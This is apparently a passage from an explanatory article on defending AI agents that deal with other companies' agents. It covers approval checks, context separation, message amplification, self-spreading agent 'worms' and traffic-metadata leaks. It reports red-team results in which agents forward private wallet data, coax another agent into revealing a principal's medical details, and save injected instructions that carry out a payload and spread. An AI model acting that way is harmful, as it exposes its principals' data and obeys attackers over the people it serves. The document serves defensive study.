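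Software can also check an action just before the agent carries it out. Hylak describes how Meta's AI support assistant would send a password reset for any account to any email address the requester supplied. He suspects the model could choose both the account and the address. If ordinary software had determined the account, clever wording wouldn't have helped the attacker.

The manufacturer's software could likewise allow payments only to the bank account on file and send each document only to recipients approved for it. The hidden review would then fail at step 5, because no supplier is an approved recipient of the price agreement, whatever the purchasing agent's model outputs. Such a check holds even against an attacker who adapts, as long as the attacker can't change the rule or its records and the agent can't bypass the check. Someone has to maintain the rules, and a supplier that does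 change its bank has to wait for an employee to confirm the change.

The check has to cover the action actually taken. Mohiuddin's draft requires MCP servers to check an address at the moment of connection, because a domain name can point to a different address a second after it is checked. It also advises against following redirects by default and recommends separate limits on outgoing traffic in the operating system, which still apply if the server's own check fails.

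### Separate contexts and placeholders

A model's context is the text it receives as input when it writes a reply. If the purchasing agent handles two suppliers in one context, that context includes the first supplier's price when the agent writes to the second, and a well-chosen question may get the agent to reveal it. If the agent uses a separate context for each counterparty, the second supplier can't extract the price, however it words its questions. The agent's memory, files and tools must also be separated, or it could look the price up.

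Keeping contexts separate has drawbacks. The agent Ash accepted an impostor as its owner because its earlier suspicions hadn't carried over to a new private channel. Warnings about a counterparty should therefore be available in every context, even though prices aren't. The purchasing agent also has to compare suppliers, so some component must see both quotations. If the quotations arrive in a fixed format, ordinary software can rank them without showing either one to a model that writes to suppliers.

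Hylak would divide agents by task too. An agent that helps with someone's mental health needs to know a lot about them, but it shouldn't be able to message a co-worker. He thinks several such agents are probably safer than one with access to everything. That depends on what the agents tell one another. If the health agent answers every question from the calendar agent, separating them does little to protect the person.

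Placeholders protect single values. The model sees a label such as "delivery address", and software outside the model inserts the real address just before sending. The model never has the value, so unlike the agent that held the code 1234, it can't leak it with commas between the characters. The software must also tie each label to a field and a recipient, or an attacker could persuade the agent to put the label into a message to the wrong party. The protection then doesn't depend on how the attacker words the request.

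A placeholder works less well for a value the agent has to reason about, such as a spending limit. The software can keep the limit hidden and tell the agent only whether an offer is within it. But if the agent passes those answers on, the supplier can work out the limit by proposing one price after another. If the supplier starts out knowing only that the limit is below $16,384, it can halve the range with each truthful answer and narrow it to $16 after ten. The manufacturer's software should therefore restrict how many such answers one counterparty gets, or have the agent make its own offer and say nothing about the limit.

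### Asking a person

An owner can require a person to approve consequential actions, such as making a payment or releasing a confidential file. That person may notice, for example, that no supplier has ever asked for a competitor's price agreement. But people are slow, and they stop reading the requests if they come too often. Hylak expects users who get too many permission requests to eventually switch them off.

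A broad approval can also cover later requests that the user would not have approved. Ox Security tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the older model Haiku 3.5. A malicious MCP server asked for a harmless file, and the user approved the request with an "always allow" setting. The server then requested a sensitive file and got it without another prompt. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic responded that the setting works as documented and that the model's detection of malicious content is not a security boundary.

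Louck and colleagues suggest asking the user to approve a set of related actions all at once. In their example, the user approves $1,000 for a hotel, $500 for a flight and $50 for a taxi, and the resulting token covers only those payments and expires after five minutes. This reduces the number of prompts without giving the agent open-ended permission.

The approval screen should show the amount, the recipient and any file names directly from the pending action. If the agent writes the summary, an injected instruction can influence the summary too, and the employee may approve "documents required for delivery" without seeing that the file is the price agreement.

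## How can forwarding turn one message into thousands?

Suppose the supplier is out of bearings, and its sales agent forwards the manufacturer's request to five distributors. Each distributor that is also out of stock forwards it to five more. Hundreds of companies may soon be paying for model calls to process the purchasing agent's one message, even though nobody meant any harm. This is called amplification, the growth of one input message into many messages, model calls or costs for others.

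Amplification is easiest to abuse through an open forwarder, an agent or relay that passes on messages from any sender to any recipient. Email had this problem in the 1990s.

### Open mail relays

When engineers wrote SMTP, the main email standard, in 1982, many computers couldn't reach one another directly, so operators let their servers pass on strangers' mail as a courtesy. Most users worked at universities and research sites and had little reason to abuse this.

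In the mid-1990s, spammers started using these servers. SMTP lets a sender hand over one copy of a message with a list of recipients, and the server delivers a copy to each. Over a telephone modem, a spammer could hand over a 10-kilobyte advertisement with 100 addresses in a few seconds, and the relay would send out a megabyte. The relay's owner paid for the traffic and received the complaints, because recipients got the mail from the relay.

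In 1998, version 8.9 of Sendmail, the most widely used mail server at the time, began to refuse such mail by default. An IETF recommendation followed in 1999. Volunteers also published lists of open relays, and servers that used the lists rejected all mail from those relays, so a careless owner's own mail could be rejected too. With the new default, a server accepts mail to or from its own users but doesn't forward mail between strangers. Spam continued because spammers moved on to hijacked home computers, but ordinary mail servers largely stopped multiplying it.

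A relay company for agents can adopt the same rule and carry only messages that one of its customers sends or receives. The rule is harder to apply to an agent, which usually has no setting for relaying. An agent may pass something on whenever a request seems to call for it, and it writes the new message in its own words.

### How fast a message multiplies

Suppose each recipient either ignores a message or forwards it to k others, and the probability that it forwards is q. On average, each message then leads to this many new ones:

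R = kq

If k = 5 and q = 0.4, then R = 2, and the number of messages doubles with every hop, or forwarding step. The first message and ten generations of forwarding add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 messages. A limit of three hops reduces the total to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. When R is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last, and the expected total never exceeds 1 / (1 − R). The table shows the expected totals for k = 5, including the first message:

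| Chance of forwarding (q) | R | After three hops | After ten hops | However long it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.19 | 0.95 | 3.7 | 8.6 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 4 | 11 | No limit |
| 0.40 | 2 | 15 | 2,047 | No limit |

The formula assumes that agents decide independently and that nobody gets the same message twice. Neither assumption is quite true of the distributors. Many of their agents may run on the same model, so if one forwards a text, the others probably will too. In a market with 300 distributors, most of the later requests would go to agents that had already received one. Unless those agents recognise the request, they will process it again.

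Chance also makes individual messages vary widely around the averages. With q = 0.4, the first recipient ignores the message 60 per cent of the time, and about 64 per cent of messages eventually die out. This offers little protection, because an attacker who sends ten messages has about a 99 per cent chance that at least one keeps spreading.

Owners need separate limits on messages, model calls and spending, because the number of messages doesn't determine the other two. If every recipient makes five model calls at two cents each, 2,047 messages cost about $205. But a single message that asks an agent to compare every bearing in a large catalogue can cause hundreds of calls without anyone forwarding it. Purchases can cost far more than calls. If each of the 2,047 recipients ordered a $50 sample in response to the request, they would spend more than $100,000 in total.

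### Six agents and one message

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a case in which one message caused many model calls without copies needing to multiply. The researchers tested a live internal platform with over 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, and a timer activated them every few minutes. They could post in a forum, message one another, trade goods and send money.

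In a message presented as a relay game, the researchers asked one agent to send back private data from its principal's wallet, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group did so. The message returned to the first agent after six hops and kept circulating for over twelve minutes. The relay used more than 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the agents' principals, and stopped only when the agents reached their action limits.

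In this game, each agent picked one successor, so k = 1, and the agents kept complying, so q was close to 1. R was therefore about 1, and the chain neither grew nor shrank. R is also 1 when k = 5 and q = 0.2, but that chain would eventually end by chance, when every recipient in a generation ignored the message. When every agent forwards every time, the chain runs until a budget or a person stops it. If each agent in the game had refused one time in 100, the chain would have ended after 100 messages on average.

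At two cents a call, the bill would have been only about $2. More seriously, the loop used up the agents' tool budgets and may have kept them from their principals' work. The platform enforced a 30-minute delay between posts, but evidently not between direct messages. Microsoft Research gives no success rate for the game, so the test shows that such a loop is possible but not how often one would start.

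In another test on the platform, the forwarding was harder to recognise. The researchers told an agent named Charlie that it was the "onboarding buddy" of another agent, Bob, and asked it to find out about Bob's set-up and report back. Charlie rewrote the request as a friendly questionnaire. Over five messages, Bob disclosed its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact, and Charlie passed the answers on.

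Charlie acted as an open forwarder, although it never copied a message. An open mail relay passed on the spammer's text, but Charlie wrote the text that Bob received, and nothing in it could be traced to the researchers. Applying the email rule here would require the owner's software to stop an agent from contacting third parties while it works on a stranger's request, unless the agent's principal has approved that kind of contact.

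### Messages that spread themselves

A message can last much longer if agents save it in a file that they read every time they start. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026; called ClawWorm in an earlier version) tested such a message on OpenClaw, the framework that *Agents of Chaos* also used. OpenClaw loads an agent's standing instructions from files that the agent can edit.

An infected agent passes its instructions to a new contact by sending a web link, recommending a "skill" package or pasting the text into the chat. If the contact adds them to its standing instructions, it carries out a payload at its next start and passes the instructions on in its ordinary replies. The infected agent can try three times, with up to eight turns per attempt. Zhang, Wei and their co-workers counted a trial as a success only if the contact saved the instructions, carried out the payload and passed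 the instructions on.

Attacks succeeded in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials on five models. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 84 per cent for MiniMax-M2.5. Repeated attempts made a large difference, since only 22 per cent of first attempts on Kimi K2.5 succeeded. Skill packages were the most effective route, succeeding 82 per cent of the time.

To estimate the spread, Zhang and colleagues assume that each infected agent meets five others per cycle. R is then 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2 for Kimi K2.5, the same value as in the last row of the table. Both estimates are only as reliable as the assumed number of contacts.

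Within this model, R = 2 understates the spread for two reasons. First, growth depends only on forwarding, and some agents forwarded the message without carrying out the payload. Kimi K2.5 forwarded it 55 per cent of the time, which gives R = 2.75. Second, infected agents stay infected and keep meeting others. If each one infects two more per cycle, the number of infected agents triples each cycle instead of doubling. Ten cycles then produce 3^10 = 59,049 infected agents, compared with 2,047 messages under doubling, if enough agents exist and nobody cleans up the infected ones.

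Outside the laboratory, the spread would probably be slower. Zhang's team point out that real channels carry a lot of other traffic, and that people may notice a strange request to change an agent's settings. Pasted text also becomes less effective as agents rephrase it. In tests of up to five hops, pasted text got through each hop 74 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for skill packages, which agents pass on unchanged.

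In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied messages that spread mainly by persuasion. Some contained a belief, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI, and others a small action, such as writing an advertisement to a file. A language model wrote candidate messages. Over several rounds, the researchers kept the ones that spread best and had the model revise them.

They tested the results on a team of six coding agents and on a chain of agents that met in pairs. In the chain, each agent started every meeting with an empty context, so a message could survive only in files. Harmful beliefs spread less well than harmless ones. Susceptibility depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass anything on, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

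The infection rate also depended on where an agent saved the message. Agents that wrote it into their standing instructions infected the next agent 55 per cent of the time. For agents that saved it in another file, the rate was 17 per cent, mostly because they didn't pass it on after waking up. If p is the chance of infection per meeting, each infected agent has to meet more than 1/p others for the number of infections to keep growing, which is the same condition as R > 1. That takes two meetings at 55 per cent and six at 17 per cent.

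### What stopped the spread

The two studies tested different defences, and they disagree about the one they share:

| Defence | AgentWorm | Mind viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the agent's instructions | Success fell from 65% to 37% with the strictest wording | Near-total immunity |
| Blocking shell commands | The payload failed, but agents still passed the message on (70%, against 76% before) | – |
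| Running all tools in a disposable sandbox | No infections | – |
| Giving agents a task | – | Less spread, mostly because infected agents got distracted |
| Presenting the contact as social media | – | Much less spread |

Even with the strictest warning, R for AgentWorm would be 5 × 0.37 = 1.85, so the message would still spread to a growing number of agents. In *Mind Viruses*, by contrast, a short warning about self-spreading ideas remained effective even when the researchers developed new messages to defeat it. Warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to clean up their own files.

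The route may explain part of the difference, because a skill package can put its instructions into the same file as the warning, where the model gives both equal weight. But even pasted text succeeded 35 per cent of the time against the strictest warning in AgentWorm. The two teams used different models and wording, and AgentWorm's warning concerned changes to settings, not self-spreading messages as such. Nobody has tested the two warnings side by side, and until someone does, an owner shouldn't rely on a warning alone.

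The sandbox works without the owner having to persuade the model of anything, because OpenClaw discards everything the agent writes there when the session ends, including changes to its standing instructions. But an agent that needs a memory has to save something. The figures from Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that, as a compromise, it could be allowed to keep notes but not edit its standing instructions. If each agent had five meetings, R would be 5 × 0.17 = 0.85 instead of 5 × 0.55 = 2.75, and the spread would die out. This is only suggestive, because the agents chose where to save the message, and those that saved it outside their standing instructions may have been less convinced by it to begin with.

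Few owners seem to use the sandbox. Zhang and co-workers found 82 readable OpenClaw configurations on GitHub, and none had the sandbox switched on. Most were templates or backups, so they are weak evidence about agents in use.

Some resistance also arose without the owners' help. On Microsoft's platform, one agent wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post, and other agents later used its language to refuse attacks that had worked before. The researchers had no comparison group, so the manifesto may not have been the cause. A false warning could spread the same way.

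Papadopoulos's team found several attempts to start such messages on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but no sign that any had spread very successfully. Their own messages failed on a local copy of the site, except for a hybrid that used an install script to overwrite the agent's instructions directly. They consider mind viruses a real but limited risk for now. An attacker doesn't need forwarding on a site where any post can reach any agent, because they can post the message a thousand times themselves.

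That argument is weaker for agents that accept messages only from approved contacts. An attacker who can't write to the supplier directly may still reach it through the manufacturer's purchasing agent, which is on the supplier's list. So although allow-lists keep out most unwanted messages, they make self-spreading ones more useful to an attacker.

### Notifications aimed at a bystander

Amplification doesn't always require a language model to make a mistake. In a reflection attack, an A2A client registers a webhook for task updates but gives a victim's address instead of its own:

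1. The attacker asks the supplier's sales agent for a large quotation and names the victim's web server as the address for updates.
2. The sales agent starts work, and its server sends each update to the victim.
3. The attacker makes the same request to many other agents.

The victim doesn't need to have an agent. Its logs show traffic from the supplier and other respectable companies but not from the attacker, who never contacts it.

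Ghumare explains that in version 1.0 every update a client would have received over an open connection goes to the webhook as a separate request. A task with 200 updates produces 200 requests, and 100 such tasks at different agents produce 20,000. Servers must try to deliver each update at least once and may send duplicates. If the victim's server fails under the load, retries can add to it. The sample retry policy in Docs.rs' *a2a-protocol-server 0.5.0*, a code library for A2A servers, allows five attempts, which could turn 20,000 requests into 100,000.

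Unlike forwarded messages, this traffic doesn't keep multiplying, because the victim doesn't pass it on. The attacker also has to get past each agent's authentication. But agents that serve strangers are easy to reach, and the attacker needs only one request per task.

The A2A project's documentation warns that malicious clients could turn servers into amplifiers this way. It recommends lists of approved addresses, firewall rules for outgoing traffic and a test of address ownership. For the test, the server sends a unique code to the proposed address and starts notifications only if the receiver responds correctly, for example by returning the code. A victim that knows nothing about the task won't respond correctly, but it still receives the test request, so servers should also limit how many tests they send to one address.

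The test is only a recommendation, and Svix's *a2a push notifications*, a guide from a company that sells webhook services, criticizes the protocol for having no standard exchange for it. Each developer has to design one. The code library on Docs.rs rejects private network addresses by default, but a bystander's web server has a public address, so this check alone would not stop the attack.

An owner can also avoid the problem by not offering webhooks to strangers. A new buyer's agent can check its task's status at intervals instead, so every request uses some of the buyer's resources too. The supplier could offer webhooks once it has verified the buyer's domain, and accept only addresses on that domain.

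### Limits that hold when forwarders cheat

Microsoft Research suggests limiting how many times a message can be forwarded and how fast agents can send messages, and quarantining messages that seem to be spreading, but it hasn't tested these measures. When agents have different owners, the limits also have to work when some agents ignore them, whether because their owners are dishonest or an attacker has taken them over.

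An agent that won't forward messages for strangers removes itself from the chain, whatever other agents do. If R = 2 and half the agents refuse, R falls to 1, and any further refusals make the message die out. If R = 4.2, about 76 per cent would have to refuse to bring it down to 1. But refusing strangers doesn't help against a message like AgentWorm, because the agent that passes it on is often a known contact. Software should check who first sent a request and whether the principal's own task requires forwarding it.

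Each server can check callback addresses without anyone else's cooperation. A victim is still exposed to servers that skip the check, but if 90 out of 100 servers perform it, the attacker's traffic falls by about 90 per cent.

A hop limit stored as a number that each forwarder reduces by one doesn't stop a dishonest forwarder, who can reset it. The originator can instead sign a grant that allows, say, three hops, and each forwarder can add a signed link that names the next recipient, as in a delegation chain. A forwarder then can't remove earlier links without breaking the chain. It can still send the message to a thousand recipients at once, because the chain limits only the number of hops.

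A cheat can also discard the chain and send the text as a new message, though it has to sign that message, so recipients can hold it responsible. With R = 2 and a limit of three hops, the last generation has eight messages. If one in eight of their recipients starts a new chain this way, each set of 15 messages leads on average to another set, and the spread can continue without limit. An honest agent can also start a new chain by accident, as Charlie did when it wrote its own questionnaire. The owner's software therefore has to attach the existing chain to anything an agent sends while working on a forwarded request.

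**Detecting duplicates.** If each agent remembers the identifiers of messages it has handled, it can drop a message that comes back, which ends the loop. The first agent in the relay game would have stopped the message after six hops. One honest agent is enough to end a loop if the identifier hasn't been changed. A dishonest agent can change it, so the originator should sign the identifier together with the content. But a reworded copy with a new signature looks like a new message. Duplicate detection also doesn't slow a message that keeps reaching new agents, because each one is seeing it for the first time.

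The A2A documentation recommends single-use identifiers and timestamps for notifications too, so that nobody can capture an old one and resend it. A legitimate server may deliver the same update twice, so a receiver should ignore the second copy without treating the sender as an attacker.

**Charging the originator.** The originator could attach a prepaid budget of $1, from which each recipient collects 10 cents before its model reads the message. At most ten recipients would then process it, however many copies the forwarders send. Each recipient has to collect the money from an issuer that keeps count, because a cheating forwarder could show a signed statement of the same budget to a thousand recipients. The issuer then learns who is dealing with whom. A cheating forwarder could still waste the originator's dollar, but no more than that, and it would have to pay for any new message itself.

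No such system is in general use between agents, so for now an owner's most dependable limit is a cap on its own agent. The cap holds even if every other agent cheats, as long as ordinary software enforces it outside the model. A limit of this kind ended Microsoft's relay game. But if one cap covers all of an agent's work, an attacker can use up the whole day's allowance, and the supplier's regular customers then get no answer.

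The supplier can prevent that by giving each counterparty its own allowance and keeping a separate one for strangers. If it allows each counterparty 20 model calls a day, a runaway message from the manufacturer costs the supplier at most 40 cents a day and doesn't affect other buyers. But an attacker with 100 approved identities would get 2,000 calls a day.

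## What can a relay learn from messages it cannot read?

End-to-end encryption hides a manufacturer's request for 4,000 bearings from the company that runs the relay. But the company still knows that the manufacturer wrote to a bearings supplier at 9:02 on Monday, that the supplier sent a long reply, and that the manufacturer then wrote to two of the supplier's competitors. Anyone who knows the trade can guess that the manufacturer is comparing quotations.

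Metadata of this kind has long been a privacy problem for people who use email and chat apps. With agents, it may also allow interference. Agents tend to carry out a recurring task in the same steps each time, so an outsider who recognises the first steps may be able to disrupt the task before the last one.

### What each observer sees

A relay needs a delivery address for each message. Microsoft's draft protocol exposes both agents' identifiers to the relay, along with the time and length of each message. A counter in the unencrypted header also shows how many messages the sender has sent in its current turn. Agents tell the relay every 30 seconds that they are online, so the relay's operator can work out when the supplier's systems fail.

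A network observer, such as the manufacturer's internet provider, sees less than the relay does. It can record the size and timing of encrypted packets between the manufacturer and the relay, but not the agents' identifiers, which are inside the encrypted connection. To identify the supplier, it would also have to watch the supplier's connection to the relay and match the traffic on the two. If the agents connected directly, the provider would see the supplier's network address. A relay therefore hides the business relationship from network companies but reveals it to the relay company.

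A registry handles hardly any traffic, but its operator may learn the most about what an agent wants. Under Microsoft's draft, agents sign their requests to the registry, so each search for a capability includes the searcher's identifier. After the supplier accepts a contact request through the relay, the purchasing agent must also fetch the supplier's keys from the registry. That request names both agents, so the registry's operator learns about the contact too. *TessIndex* (2026) describes an agent registry that lets software state a need in ordinary language and returns the most suitable agent. If the purchasing agent asked such a registry for "4,000 bearings by Friday", the operator would learn the order details that encryption hides from the relay.

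| Observer | Who is talking | When and how much | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | Both agents' identifiers | Time, length and order of every message | The purpose in an unencrypted contact request; otherwise only by inference |
| Network observer near the manufacturer | The manufacturer's and the relay's network addresses | Size and timing of every packet | Only by inference |
| Registry | Who looked up whom | Time of each lookup | The capability searched for |

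*Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) illustrates what a registry can reveal. Calin developed the Pilot Protocol, a network whose agents encrypt their messages end to end. On 11 February 2026, the registry's statistics listed 626 agents and 1,567 links between agents that had agreed to talk to each other. More than half of the agents had also described their skills with tags such as "analytics" or "recipes".

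From these records alone, Calin could identify the best-connected agents and groups that dealt mainly with one another. Many links joined agents with neighbouring addresses. Because the registry assigns addresses in order, this suggests that those agents had registered at about the same time. On a network of companies, a competitor with the same kind of records could see which suppliers a manufacturer had approved.

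### How sizes and times reveal a task

Encryption hides the content of a message but normally leaves its length almost unchanged. This matters most when a language model streams its answer, because the server sends the text in small pieces as the model produces it, and an observer can measure the length of each piece. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct 27 per cent of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53 per cent. A later attack, Whisper Leak, inferred topics from packet sizes and timing across 28 models.

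Agents leave another trace because they work in steps. A price check might consist of a short request, a pause while the sales agent searches a database, and a long reply, while a complaint about a late delivery would produce a different pattern. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) presents AgentPrint, a method that identifies an agent from such patterns in its encrypted traffic with a user. *Detecting Shadow AI* gives AgentPrint's F1 score as 0.866. An F1 score reflects both missed detections and false alarms, and is 1 when there are neither.

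### Acting before the task ends

In a June 2026 preprint, Dangol argues that the danger goes beyond privacy. On some cryptocurrency exchanges, traders can read somebody else's pending order, buy first and profit from the change in price. Dangol claims that an outsider who can't read the agents' messages could do something similar by recognising a task from its first few messages and acting before the agents finish it.

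Suppose the purchasing agent restocks bearings every week. It always asks one supplier about stock, then asks two others for prices, and orders from the cheapest. Someone with access to the relay's records, such as its operator, a dishonest employee or an intruder, could recognise the first step, buy the remaining stock and offer it to the manufacturer at a higher price.

A few companies may be able to watch a large share of agent traffic. Dangol examined 1,424 public MCP endpoints and found that three providers fronted 75 per cent of them. These endpoints are tool servers rather than A2A agents, and although the finding shows that the providers are well placed to watch traffic, it does not show that they do so.

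To test whether the pattern reveals the task, Dangol ran sample agents published by the A2A project, each on its own server, with models from OpenAI and Google. A coordinating program used them to carry out nine types of task, each with three variants that used different combinations of agents. For 270 runs, Dangol recorded only identifiers, times, lengths and directions. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into types, then predicted the task type of each run from these records.

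The classifier's accuracy was 0.67, compared with 0.11 for guessing. It reached 0.37 with the first 30% of a run and its full accuracy with the first 40%, so an attacker would have more than half of the task left in which to act.

This result doesn't depend on streaming. When Dangol merged each streamed reply into a single observation, the average run shrank from 376 messages to 11, but accuracy fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. The classifier mainly recognised which agents took part, in what order, and how much they sent back.

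### What the knowledge is worth

An attacker can't interfere with everything, so what counts is how well it chooses its targets. Suppose a relay carries 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are valuable, and the attacker can interfere with 100. If it chose at random, it would hit 10 valuable tasks on average. If it knew everything, it would hit all 100. With the metadata, 70 of its 100 choices are valuable. The capture ratio is the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the attacker achieves:

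(70 − 10) / (100 − 10) ≈ 0.67

In general, if p is the share of tasks that are targets, and the attacker can interfere with as many tasks as there are targets, then

capture ratio = (precision − p) / (1 − p)

Precision, the share of the attacker's choices that are targets, is 0.70 here, and p is 0.10. A ratio of 0 means the metadata did not help the attacker, and 1 means the attacker chose perfectly.

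In the test with nine types, Dangol treated each type in turn as the target and found an average ratio of 0.63. If the 270 runs were evenly divided, each type had 30, and an attacker with 30 attempts would correctly pick about 3 of the target's runs by chance and about 20 using the metadata. With metadata from only the first fifth of each run, the ratio was 0.41, or about 14 correct picks.

The capture ratio depends only on the attacker's top choices, so a defence can make an attack unprofitable without making every task unrecognisable. In one test with six task types, the classifier still identified the type on a defended connection with an accuracy of 0.375, compared with 0.167 by chance. But the ratio fell to 0.02 because the classifier no longer ranked the right tasks at the top.

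Targets are also likely to be much rarer than one in nine on a real relay. Suppose 100 of 100,000 tasks are valuable, and a classifier flags 90 per cent of those but also 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 90 valuable tasks and 4,995 others, so its precision is below 2 per cent. Unless it can also rank the tasks it has flagged, the capture ratio is about 0.02. The attacker still does about 18 times better than chance. That may be enough if a wrong guess has no consequences, but a trader who has to buy bearings on every guess would soon lose money.

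Recognising the type is useful only if it helps predict the value. If the profit from interfering depends mostly on the quantity, and restocking orders vary from 40 bearings to 40,000, the attacker gains little by knowing that an order is for restocking. In a simulation, Dangol gradually removed the link between type and value, and the ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.01. Attackers also compete. If ten of them act on the same signal, each gets roughly a tenth of the gain, although the victims lose as much as before.

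### A race in a closed test

Dangol also built a working attack. A victim's agent contacted a worker agent and then tried to claim a scarce slot from another agent, which gave the slot to whoever asked first. The observer saw only the sizes and times of the opening messages, and had to use them to predict what the victim would do and claim the slot first.

Each of the three versions ran for 100 rounds per condition. The observer had to pick out the valuable tasks in the first, predict which capability the victim would look for in the second, and predict which item the victim would bid on in the third. Over ordinary encrypted connections, the observer pre-empted nearly every valuable action in all three. When the victim's software padded the opening messages to a constant size, the observer's success fell to 0.53, 0.26 and 0.18, close to the 0.50, 0.25 and 0.17 expected from blind guessing.

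The race shows that software can make the prediction and act on it quickly enough, which accuracy figures alone don't establish. It is weak evidence of how often such an attack would work in practice, because Dangol supplied the agents and the slot, gave the slot to whichever agent asked first, and made the size and timing of the opening depend on the type of task. An attacker wouldn't have the same opportunity with a supplier that sells only to approved customers or reserves stock when it issues a quotation.

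### How far the evidence goes

Dangol is a single independent author, and nobody appears to have repeated the tests or published a reply. The paper itself reports results that weaken its case. When Dangol withheld one variant of each type during training, accuracy on the withheld variants was 0.18, close to chance, and the classifier never recognised those from seven of the nine types. The classifier had learned particular sequences of steps rather than the purpose behind them. The weekly restocking would therefore be exposed, but a one-off search for an unusual part probably wouldn't.

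The attacker also needs labelled examples to learn from. A relay company could get them by buying a copy of the purchasing program that the manufacturer uses and recording that copy's traffic. That would work less well if the manufacturer had changed the order of the steps.

Agent traffic also revealed less than traffic between microservices, the small programs that make up a large website. Dangol applied the same method to records of both and recovered the type of request with an accuracy of 0.92 for microservices and 0.66 for agents. After the first tenth of a task, the accuracies were 0.87 and 0.37. Dangol's argument therefore depends on who can see the traffic. A website's owner normally sees its own microservice traffic, while the relay in our example belongs to a third company that may have reasons to exploit what it learns.

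The nearest independent evidence comes from *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), which recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten types of task, including bargaining, coding and contract analysis. All the agents used the same small model, so differences in the traffic came from the task, not the model. The observer saw the encrypted traffic between the agents and the model but not the messages between agents, so the study tested what a network observer could learn rather than what a relay could.

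A classifier identified the type of task with 85 to 86 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The abstract's maximum of 90.7 per cent is not explained in the detailed results. Without size information, the classifier was still 54 to 59 per cent accurate. Using only one agent's traffic, it was 66.5 per cent accurate when the agents talked directly to one another and 78 per cent accurate when a central planner coordinated them.

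These results are somewhat more worrying than Dangol's. Pouryousef and colleagues kept all runs of a task together when they divided their data, so they tested the classifier on tasks it hadn't seen, though the teams coordinated in a familiar way. When they trained it on one form of coordination and tested it on the other, its accuracy fell from 83 to 52 per cent. Dangol's classifier also did worse when the sequence of messages changed, but this one stayed well above chance.

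The same study identified with 97.7 per cent accuracy which of ten models had produced an answer. A2A doesn't reveal the sales agent's model to the manufacturer, but an observer on the supplier's connection to its model provider might work it out. That would help an attacker choose an injected instruction that works on that model.

*ANT* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from testing 13 methods of traffic analysis on agents. The methods could infer some of what an agent was doing, but often missed malicious tasks that resembled harmless ones. *Detecting Shadow AI* adds that an observer has to get onto the route, train separate models for each agent and provider, and accept an answer that is only probable. A relay company already meets the first requirement because it is on the route.

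### Methods of hiding the pattern

Several features of the traffic can reveal the task. In one of Dangol's recordings, which had six types of task, identifiers alone were enough to classify the task with perfect accuracy, compared with 0.167 by chance. Timing alone gave an accuracy of 0.84, message lengths 0.68, and the number and order of messages 0.45. Hiding one of these features does little good if the observer can use the others.

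The table shows the results of tasks Dangol ran over real A2A connections with different protections. Accuracy without protection was higher than in the earlier test because the tasks came from a simulation with more regular patterns. The comparison between methods is therefore more informative than the absolute figures.

| Method | How it works | Accuracy (chance 0.167) | Cost, relative to ordinary HTTPS |
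|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary HTTPS | Encrypts the contents | 0.99 | 0.26 seconds per task |
| Tor | Sends the connection through several relays, none of which knows both ends | 0.98 | 22 times the latency |
| Nym | Servers delay and shuffle packets and add dummy ones | 0.97 | 32 times the latency |
| Oblivious HTTP | One company sees the sender, another the request | 0.65 | Two companies that don't collude; no streamed updates |
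| Padding and pacing | Sends pieces of equal size at fixed intervals | 1.00 | 6 times the latency, about 5 times the bytes |
| Padding and pacing with fresh identifiers | Also uses new identifiers for each exchange | 0.32 | The same |
| Oblivious HTTP with padding and cover traffic | Also adds dummy messages so that all tasks look equally long | 0.30 | About 11 times the latency and 13 times the bytes |

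**Tor and Nym** both hide where a connection comes from, which is useful against the manufacturer's internet provider. But a relay that handles the agents' messages still sees them with their original lengths and in their original order. Dangol measured what an observer in that position, at the edge of the network, could learn. With fresh identifiers, accuracy fell to 0.65 over Tor and 0.73 over Nym, still about four times chance. Nym's poor result doesn't show that it fails against an observer inside the network, where its delays and dummy packets operate.

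**SLIM** is a messaging layer that encrypts contents so that the servers in between can't read them. AGNTCY's *A2A over SLIM* describes an experimental way to carry A2A messages over it. But SLIM delivers messages using persistent names and doesn't hide their length or timing. Dangol didn't run SLIM separately but expects it to leak the same information as HTTPS, because changing how the contents are encrypted doesn't change the traffic pattern.

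**SimpleX** is a messaging system for people that has no user accounts. Each connection uses one-way queues with their own identifiers, and the two sides set it up by exchanging an invitation outside the system. The manufacturer could use a different queue for each supplier, so a relay couldn't tell from the identifiers that the suppliers had the same customer. The relay could still see how much traffic each queue carries and when. Dangol judged SimpleX from its design and didn't measure it.

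In **Oblivious HTTP**, a first server knows who sent a request but can't read it, and passes it to a second server that can read it but doesn't know who sent it. The IETF's *Oblivious HTTP* explains that the second server can't link a request to the client or tell that two requests came from the same client. This provides unlinkability, meaning that an observer can't tell whether two exchanges involve the same agent, but only for identifiers. Neither server changes the length or timing of messages, which is why accuracy stayed at 0.65. If the companies running the two servers share their records, they can match each request to its sender.

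**Padding.** If the agents pad every message to fill 4-kilobyte pieces, a short acknowledgement and a one-page quotation each take one piece and look the same. A 40-kilobyte catalogue takes ten pieces, so the observer can still distinguish it by counting pieces. Rounding each length up to the next power of two adds fewer bytes, but it increased the bytes sent to 1.5 times the original amount and left the observer's accuracy at 0.99.

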